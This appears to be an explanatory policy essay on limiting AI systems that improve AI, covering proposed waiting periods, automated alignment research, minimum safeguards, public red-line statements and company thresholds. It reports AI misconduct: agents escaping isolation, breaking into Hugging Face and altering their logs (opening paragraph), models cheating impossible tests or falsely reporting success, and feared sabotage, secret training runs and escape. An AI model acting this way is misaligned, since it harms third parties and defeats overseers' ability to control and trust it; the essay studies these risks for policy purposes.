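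Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could poison the training data of its successors or manipulate safety research. No model is known to have done this to a frontier successor on its own initiative, but AI agents have caused harm before being released. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another, set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to alter the records of their actions. Because they were working on tests rather than AI research, the incident is evidence about containment, not about whether models would sabotage their successors.

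A waiting period could restrict internal use without stopping all development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be available to the public during the wait. In annawang's version, from *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), the wait begins when the company files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. Until it ends, staff could use the model only for safety testing, though they could keep training it. Blocking training too, annawang argues, would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. A 90-day wait would limit the loop to about four generations a year, but researchers could keep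 using older models in the meantime unless the rule also covered those.

Patel argues for requiring public release because a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor. This argument is persuasive when the developer can't control the model, because an unreliable model can do more damage with access to the training system than in a chat window. It is weaker when the problem is misuse. A model that follows instructions perfectly might still be unsafe to release, because some people would tell it to attack a hospital's computers. Vetted researchers could use the same model with much less risk of misuse, so loss of control and misuse need separate tests.

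### Could automation make AI safer?

Automating AI research does no harm in itself. An agent that finds bugs can find them in safety software. A company with millions of automated researchers could assign many of them to alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If safety improved as fast as capability, much of the case for a halt would disappear.

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about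 30 minutes on one chip, and checked its score. The agents shared results and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

The agents' methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

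The contest favored the agents, though. The people had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason for people to choose what to measure, agents to search for methods, and people to refine what the agents find.

Another of their experiments is closer to the situation a halt trigger is meant for, in which one AI system has to make a more capable one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The audit covered only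 the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the scores don't measure whether the model was safe in other ways.

All of this worked because the agents had a score to improve. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure. If a model hides its bad behaviour, for example, researchers may be unable to tell whether a new method has made the model safer or just better at hiding it.

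*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops this argument. A capability researcher can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again, but a safety researcher can't test a possibly dangerous model by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. The safety researcher has to use substitutes, such as tests for honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they prove, which people often get wrong. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistake might come to light only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

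Automation could make these mistakes harder to catch. If agents learn from human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. The agents may also share blind spots. If three safety checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. But if copies of one AI system designed all three checks and made the same mistake in each, all three could miss it once in ten cases, a hundred times as often as a company that assumed independence would expect.

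Cheating seems to depend on how hard the task is. Chen and colleagues detected it in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance. Bowkis and colleagues cite much higher rates on impossible coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but an automated safety researcher might well meet a problem it can't solve and have to report that.

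These findings are compatible. AI can already help people fix failures they know how to measure faster, but there is little evidence yet that it can speed up finding unknown failures or judging whether a whole system is safe. Chen and colleagues themselves expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, since some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes every experiment slow. Safety research that runs three times as fast still falls behind if capability advances ten times as fast. However, a halt that banned all automated research would also stop the cheap and useful kind that Chen and colleagues tested.

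### Four minimum safeguards

Some researchers would rather make automated research safer than stop it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends four safeguards that came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Its coauthors work at Chinese and Western institutions.

| What developers should do | Danger | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
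| Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI | Agents sabotage training data, experiments or safety checks | Inspect training data and experimental code |
| Detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Agents start secret training runs or forbidden research | Monitor agents, limit computing for experiments, and prepare to shut agents down |
| Quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research | Abilities improve faster than governments can respond | Let governments test internal models continuously and interview staff |
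| Protect critical AI software from theft by people or AI systems | A stolen or escaped system keeps improving elsewhere | Defend against well-funded hackers, insiders and the AI itself |

The first two safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents do most of the research. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its researchers and engineers. The other two should be ready before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic abilities with little computing power or human help, though agents may never be able to do this.

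Unlike release controls, these measures deal with what happens inside the company, and they would let useful research continue. But none of them directly limits the pace of research. A company could catch every rogue agent, keep its software secure and report each new danger the day it appeared, while its research moved ten times as fast as before. The government would know more, but it would still need two years to build the vaccine plant.

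The requirement to understand the research could slow a company down indirectly. If people had to follow every safety-critical detail, the company would have to wait whenever its agents got ahead of them. Clymer and colleagues add that developers should not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. Companies would find that standard demanding if, as Pistillo and colleagues estimate, people there review almost none of what agents do. Yet the recommendation includes no test of whether anyone understands enough, so a company under pressure could declare that its staff do.

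Disclosure also has limits. A company can report only the risks it has noticed, and it would report them only to its home government, so other countries might learn nothing. The government also needs the power to act, which Clymer and colleagues say may require new laws. When they wrote, in April 2025, the American and British AI institutes had no mechanism for tracking models used internally. The state laws have since added some reporting, but Charnock and colleagues find that California's does not specify what information about internal models companies must disclose. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

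The security safeguard may take the longest, because stopping the most capable attackers would take years and require far more than leading companies did in 2025. Clymer and colleagues say that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. But they call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and they offer no specific metric for the second threshold. If a company reached either threshold without the safeguards, the proposal would not require it to stop.

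## Which public statements call for a ban or limit on AI improving AI?

The safeguards that Clymer and colleagues recommend would let automated research continue. Since 2024, groups of scientists, Nobel laureates and campaigners have gone further and called for a rule that forbids or limits AI improving AI. Heads of government have also called for people to stay in control of AI, but their joint statement doesn't mention self-improvement. The wording of these texts affects what a company could still do. For example, a laboratory that wanted to hand all its research to AI might need a person's approval under one text and a reliable off switch under another.

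### From Beijing to Rome

Scientists from China and the West proposed a "red line" on self-improvement in March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", such as a model designing its own successor. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, one of China's top computer scientists, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI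 Red Lines*, published by the research group FAR.AI.

The statement is not binding, but the scientists proposed ways to enforce it. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing or capability. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their AI rules to keep access to global markets. The burden would be on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. The scientists also wanted working tests for each red line before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing it.

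The best-known campaign since then is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a Berkeley research centre organised it. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The campaign now lists more than 300 people and 90 organisations as signatories.

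The Global Call urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but it doesn't specify any red lines. Self-improvement appears only in the campaign's answers to common questions, where one of many example red lines would prohibit AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers say that they endorse no particular line and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. Signing the Global Call therefore doesn't mean endorsing a ban on self-improvement. One signatory is Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which plans to build an automated AI researcher.

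The organisers envision a treaty that would set common rules, enforced by national regulators that would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that companies and countries comply. Six dangers came up repeatedly at the campaign's six workshops, including "loss of control", but self-improvement was not listed separately.

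The Rome Declaration of July 2026 calls on organisations not to start, and governments not to permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without "the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems" (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). It came out of a meeting at the pope's summer retreat near Rome, where more than 200 people discussed AI and nuclear war. They included 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations (Aleteia, *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race*, 2026), and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026).

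This rule is narrower than the Beijing one. It applies only to full automation and doesn't require approval. A company could leave all its research to AI as long as it could monitor the systems and stop them. That condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because people monitoring a system depend on records of its actions, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to alter theirs. The declaration leaves open whether one AI system watching another counts as a means to monitor.

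The participants asked for a treaty to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but not for one on AI self-improvement. They called for shared verification and evaluations that would make a coordinated slowdown in AI development possible. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on what governments and developers did next. Two weeks later, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders signed a separate appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools to slow automated AI development rather than for a ban.

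### The campaign for a limit

The central demand of AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) is to "limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect, which organises international events on AI safety, published the statement with CeSIA and The Future Society on 24 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it.

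The signatories object that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn these limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify. An independent authority would make developers show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems used only internally, which release rules can miss. Independent auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Governments would also prepare an international response to serious incidents, with ways to shut systems down. But the signatories don't propose a threshold, so "limit" could mean anything from slightly slower research to a near-total stop. They also called on governments to open negotiations. A year earlier, the Global Call had set the end of 2026 as the deadline for finishing them.

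The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, also signed that statement. On 28 September its policy director published a shorter statement alone, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel wrote that countries should press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until "the research to make ...". Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could help verify a future agreement between China and the United States, and warns them against shielding AI companies from legal liability.

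In November, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He also wants the company to push for laws that would make its competitors stop. His demand appears in the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which promotes an open letter signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker, the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin and several Nobel laureates, among others. The lines quoted there from the letter condemn Anthropic's ambitions but don't propose a rule, so Aguirre's demand shouldn't be attributed to all the signatories.

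### What governments and officials have said

Government leaders have been more cautious. On 21 September 2026, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) with 22 names, mostly heads of state and government. They came from countries including Norway, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not from the United States or China. Three days later, AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

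The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they don't mention self-improvement. They call on companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. If "deployment" means release to the public, a company could use a model to build the next one before any required test. The leaders also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They don't propose any thresholds, though one could concern automated research.

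The Global Call's organisers argue that red lines are the least that rival states can agree on. For self-improvement, the leaders' statement is some evidence against this, because it contains no such line even though it has no American or Chinese signatories.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, seems to have gone further. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers on 14 September. AI Safety Connect states that Türk asked companies to limit self-improvement. Brakel says Türk asked countries to press companies to limit it until research has made it safe. Neither quotes the letter on this point. The UN's news summary, republished in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), lists other requests, such as incident reports, verification of what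 AI systems can do and checks on their effects on human rights. It doesn't mention self-improvement, so this request was probably not the letter's main subject.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned on 30 November that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction, but he did not propose to ban self-improvement (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The provisions on human oversight could include a rule on self-improvement, depending on what countries negotiate.

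| Text | What it would forbid or limit | Who would have to comply | Exception | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | AI able to copy or improve itself, or to create an equal or better system | Developers, under national rules that meet a global standard | Explicit human approval and assistance | No end date |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, example only | Developing or deploying AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself | Developers, under a treaty and national laws | Explicit human authorisation | No end date |
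| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, July 2026 | Fully automated recursive self-improvement | Any organisation, and governments that might permit it | Means to monitor and halt the systems | No end date |
| Türk, 14 September 2026, as Brakel reports it | Use of recursive self-improvement, to an unspecified degree | Companies, under pressure from countries | None stated | Until research has made it safe |
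| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | No rule on self-improvement | – | – | – |
| AI Safety Connect, 24 September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, with a threshold still to be set | Companies, under an independent authority | None stated | Until it can be done safely |
| Brakel, 28 September 2026 | Use of recursive self-improvement, to an unspecified degree | Companies, under pressure from countries | None stated | Until research has made it safe |
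| Manchester Compact, proposed November 2026 | No specific rule on self-improvement | – | – | – |

### When does a person's approval count?

The Beijing scientists would allow AI to improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". The Global Call's example requires authorisation but not assistance, and Field and colleagues omit "and assistance" when they quote the Beijing rule.

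The shorter rule, which requires only authorisation, permits much more than the Beijing rule. Suppose AI agents design, train and test a new model by themselves, and a manager then signs a form to put it into use. The shorter rule allows this, but the Beijing rule arguably doesn't, because the manager hasn't helped to make the model. On that reading, the scientists proposed a ban on fully automated AI development, even with human approval.

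But this depends on what counts as assistance. If supplying chips and electricity is enough, then people assist every AI system. If people have to contribute to the research itself, a regulator has to decide how much, which brings back the problem of measuring how automated the research is.

A person who routinely approves whatever the AI proposes would satisfy the words "explicit human approval", because none of these texts requires an approver to understand a proposal, to have time to read it, or ever to refuse one. If a company's agents proposed 10,000 changes a day and 20 people reviewed them in eight-hour shifts, each change would get just under a minute. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 100 people. The company could show an inspector 10,000 approvals a day while the agents determined the direction of the research.

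The approvers could also be the company's own employees, who may not want to hold up a project they have worked on for months. Approval is also a weak safeguard if the AI has misled the person who gives it. The Beijing scientists addressed part of this problem with a separate red line against AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The Global Call's list of examples doesn't include a similar red line.

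A stricter rule could test whether the approval makes any difference. For example, an inspector could slip flawed proposals into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. AI Safety Connect instead asks for an independent authority that developers would have to satisfy, so the decision wouldn't depend on approval from someone inside the company.

### Does everyday research already break the rule?

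If the Beijing rule requires a person to approve every change that helps build a better model, AI companies almost certainly violate it already. In May 2026, Claude wrote 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, according to the technology magazine Stuff, and the share has grown since. Some of that code helps build later versions of Claude. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review only a tiny share of what AI agents do. The actions people skip probably include many trivial ones, such as opening a file, so they may check a larger share of the changes that matter. Even so, it is hard to believe that someone explicitly approves every one of those changes.

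If the rule only requires people to approve a project, the same companies comply. For example, researchers set the task and chose the failures to fix when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the more capable Opus 4.8. But a company could also comply by approving a single project called "build the next model" and leaving everything else to AI. A regulator could therefore read the rule as forbidding either what companies do every day or hardly anything.

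The words "be able to" are also hard to apply because they concern what a system could do rather than what it does. If a model could train a better one after escaping its secure server, a regulator might find it in breach even while it sat idle, or might decide that good security makes it unable to improve itself.

It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed gave the example of compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip and often make the code run faster. Taken literally, a ban on software that improves AI could cover compilers. The Global Call's example covers only systems that can "significantly" improve themselves, but it has no threshold for "significantly". AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time was small, but a company that finds many such changes could gain a lot.

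The Rome Declaration mostly avoids these problems because it applies only to fully automated self-improvement. Everyday work at Anthropic would not have violated it in August 2026, when the company had found no part of its research that was fully autonomous. But the rule, like any trigger set at full automation, might apply too late.

### The case for a broad rule

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA and was a lead organiser of the Global Call, has defended a broad red line on self-improvement. When a critic suggested that the most important red line should be on superintelligence itself, Segerie agreed that such a line was needed, but said he wanted one on self-improvement to also cover systems that would be "precursors to this type of system".

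A good argument for a rule on self-improvement is that it could apply early, while people still understand the research and can stop it. If governments wait until someone has built a superintelligent system, they may have to enforce a ban against a system that can outwit them. On this argument, it isn't a serious objection that the rule would cover some work that turns out to be harmless. Governments could agree on the general rule first and let a technical body work out the details, which fits the organisers' plan to leave definitions to scientists and diplomats.

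But this argument for drawing the line early doesn't settle where to draw it. Almost any AI coding tool could be a precursor to AI that does research alone. Applying the rule to all of them would ban tools that programmers use every day. If regulators applied it only to cases that worried them, companies could not know in advance what was allowed, and a regulator under political pressure could always find a reason to wait. A broad rule therefore needs a threshold that regulators can measure, such as the share of research that AI leads.

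A ban on AI improving AI would not necessarily prevent superintelligence. People could still find better methods themselves and train larger models as they obtained more chips. They might get there more slowly, which would give governments more time to prepare, but the ban would not replace a rule on the most capable systems.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

In interviews, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about red lines for automated AI research. Field and colleagues defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments if crossed, so it is closer to a halt trigger than to a permanent ban. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

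A more precise limit can be less closely tied to the danger. A government could forbid any model that scores above 80% on a certain test of research skill, and it would be clear which models were forbidden. But a model that scored 85% might be unable to run a research project, while one that scored 75% might greatly accelerate its developer's work. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" addresses the danger more directly but is much harder to check. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that there was "an inherent struggle here".

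Interviewees also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a frontier company expected that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Some interviewees thought enforcement would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. This objection is stronger against a rule that covers every use of AI in programming than against one that covers a few companies with enormous computing centres.

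The interviewees also worried that governments might draw the line too early and block useful work, or draw it too late for it to help. One researcher at a frontier company thought AI might reach a chosen threshold and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Events since the 2025 interviews give this some support. A rule against AI writing most of a company's code might have sounded sensible then. Anthropic has long since passed that point, yet in August 2026 Claude led only about a quarter of the company's work. That threshold would have come too early, but this doesn't show that later ones would too. A former frontier-company researcher was more favourable, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule can't take circumstances into account, but it also gives companies no room to argue for an exception.

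Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, and five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often unprompted. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, more information about internal models, and meaningful human oversight. Governments could then adapt as the technology changed. But a government that receives a worrying report still has to decide what to do, perhaps within weeks if research is moving quickly. A threshold agreed in advance would settle part of that decision, and regulators would need much the same reports to know when a company had reached it.

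The views of these 25 people may not be common in other countries. Interviewees familiar with Chinese AI research said that many people there doubt an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. Field and colleagues had too little data to do more than speculate about differences between countries. If the interviewees are right, the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement may not represent the views of most of their colleagues. A government that thinks an intelligence explosion is far off also has less reason to accept a rule against it.

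## Where have proposed thresholds been set?

The public statements mostly leave it to governments to set the threshold, but the leading AI companies have already set their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that specifies which AI abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Their thresholds for automated research are based on either how far AI could replace researchers or how much faster AI progress has become. A proposal from outside the companies would instead use the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

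### Replacing the researchers

Anthropic's earlier threshold, set in October 2024, would be met if a model could fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only" researcher at the company. In March 2025 Anthropic separated this threshold from a higher one, at which AI would dramatically accelerate progress.

The entry-level threshold could be crossed fairly early, because a company that has automated the work of its junior researchers still needs senior ones to choose the problems and judge the results. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

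Part of the evidence came from asking staff. In a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, one thought that a later model, Mythos Preview, could already replace an entry-level researcher (Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall after further discussion with the researchers.

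METR reviewed the evidence Anthropic had published on Opus 4.6, including a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was so small that two or three respondents could change the result, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but largely because of other evidence.

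The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July 2026 no longer contains the entry-level test. Its threshold is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the threshold.

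This test is clearer than the old one but is met much later. By Amdahl's law, AI that did 90% of the research could speed it up by as much as ten times without replacing the entire staff. METR had similarly objected in its review that Anthropic's argument overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic's policy now covers that case with a separate test of speed. It also says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible, but it doesn't set any.

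Google DeepMind has a similar test in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the "automation" level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean at least one team, in which case a model that could automate the work of a small group tuning chip software might qualify. It could also mean every team, which would make the test nearly as demanding as Anthropic's.

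OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The upper level, Critical, is fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives "a superhuman research-scientist agent" as one leading indicator of this level, meaning that such an agent should appear before AI research accelerates.

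OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". The agents Chen and colleagues tested were arguably superhuman at fixing known safety failures, but few would call them superhuman scientists. If the term means better than the best people at every part of research, the warning would come too late to be of much use.

A company can also influence the result of any replacement test, because it decides what work its researchers do. It could keep a few people on tasks that AI does slightly worse and report that the models can't replace everyone. Planned Obsolescence avoids this problem by proposing a thought experiment about how much progress would slow if the company dismissed its whole technical staff, but no company would run that experiment in practice.

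### Speeding up progress

Anthropic's policy also treats the threshold as met if AI doubles the pace of progress. For this to apply, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without a significant contribution from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest rate the company saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

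For example, suppose capabilities rose by at most 10 points a year on some index before AI helped much, and would now rise by 12 without AI's help. Progress would have to reach 24 points a year to meet the threshold, because it must be at least double each of these rates.

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In an example from Anthropic, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow ninefold twice in a year, or 81-fold. If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so methods would have to improve three times as fast as before.

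Speeding up improvements in methods takes a larger increase in research labour, because researchers also need chips for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

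Anthropic has had trouble wording this test. The February 2026 version referred to AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, which some readers took to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant or slowed down, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

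Under the July decision, the company could depend on AI for half its progress without meeting the threshold. This would happen if good ideas became so scarce that progress would otherwise fall to half its old pace, but AI doubled it again. Anthropic's reason for the decision is that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. That is reasonable if speed is the only danger, but people could also lose their understanding of the research while its pace stays the same, and a speed test would not detect this.

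Google DeepMind's "acceleration" level applies once the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The framework doesn't specify how much faster progress must be. Because the level is reached only after progress has accelerated, it gives no advance warning.

OpenAI's lagging indicator for the Critical level is met when AI causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

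*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 critique, argues that OpenAI's threshold would be triggered far too late. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the 2024 pace would equal 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the trigger went off. The critique rounds this up to about three years. It also generously assumes that progress jumps straight to five times the old pace and stays there. A gradual rise would add further progress before the count began, and the pace might well keep rising afterwards. Anthropic's test requires only a doubling, so the critique treats it as the better of the two.

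The critique also complains that OpenAI does not explain what a generational improvement is, how to decide that two improvements are equivalent, or how long "several months" lasts. A company could avoid the threshold by treating each new model as a minor update. It isn't obvious, for example, whether OpenAI's recent step from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is a generation, part of one, or too small to count, and version numbers don't help because OpenAI chooses them.

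Measurement is difficult even with better definitions. The critique cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of pre-training methods doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% range), a roughly threefold difference. Researchers measure gains from post-training even less precisely. The critique suggests that a fivefold acceleration might therefore be hard to tell from measurement error, but this objection applies more strongly to the critique's preferred twofold test. Some errors would cancel out if a company measured both periods in the same way. Even so, a lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

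Mythos Preview's apparent lead over the trend depended on which models it was compared with. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, it appeared to represent six months' progress in two months. When outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, which also includes other companies' models, it was about on trend. Todd suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that it trained an unusually large model and could not keep increasing computing at that rate. Neither would count as AI accelerating research. Anthropic's requirement that automation plausibly explain the increase is meant to exclude such cases, but Anthropic would decide whether the explanation is plausible, probably using evidence it wants to keep secret.

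### Completing longer tasks

The critique of OpenAI's threshold proposes a simpler rule of halting when the METR time horizon passes two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The two-month figure is based on roughly how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The critique describes the number as somewhat arbitrary and possibly too permissive. An independent body would measure the time horizon, so companies would not decide whether they had crossed the threshold.

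When asked why training shouldn't stop immediately, the proposal's defender in the comments agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future threshold was politically easier to accept. The objection to waiting was that each new model makes a later pause harder, and that companies and countries may not keep a promise to stop.

Time horizons allow a rough estimate of how soon AI might reach the threshold. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 334 hours in two months. METR reported in November 2026 that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that these double about every 3.6 months.

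334 ÷ 27 ≈ 12.4, which is about 3.6 doublings

3.6 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 13 months

If the trend continued, public models would reach the threshold around the end of 2027, though small changes in the assumptions would move that date considerably.

| Assumption changed | Months until the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| The horizon doubles every 3 months | 11 |
| The horizon doubles every 5 months | 18 |
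| The present horizon is really 13.5 hours | 17 |
| Two months means calendar time, or about 1,460 hours | 21 |

The last row matters because the critique does not specify whether it means working months or calendar months. METR counts working time, so 334 hours is the natural reading. However, the critique gave the world roughly two years to prepare, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Todd puts the horizon of Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, at 14 hours. At that rate, horizons would reach 334 hours in only 16 months, but 1,460 hours in just under two years. A concrete rule would need to specify which kind of month it uses.

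The trend may also change. Todd writes that many people expect horizons to grow at an increasing rate, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter on Todd's article doubts this, since a junior programmer who can complete a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily direct a large project for a year. Nobody has seen a model with a horizon near 334 hours, so the calculation assumes that a trend in tasks lasting minutes to days will hold for tasks lasting months.

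A model could also meet the threshold without being able to do two months of research reliably. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%. If that ratio held, a model with a two-month horizon at 50% would complete tasks of about 24 hours, or three working days, 80% of the time. The test tasks are also better defined than much real research.

On the other hand, the threshold could come too late. If Cotra is right about Anthropic, AI had already doubled the pace of progress there when public models were still more than three doublings short of the two-month threshold. A company with better models in-house would also be closer to the threshold than the public figures suggest. An independent evaluator makes the result harder to manipulate, but only if the company has to submit its in-house models too. Otherwise, it could keep its best model for research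 and submit a weaker one.
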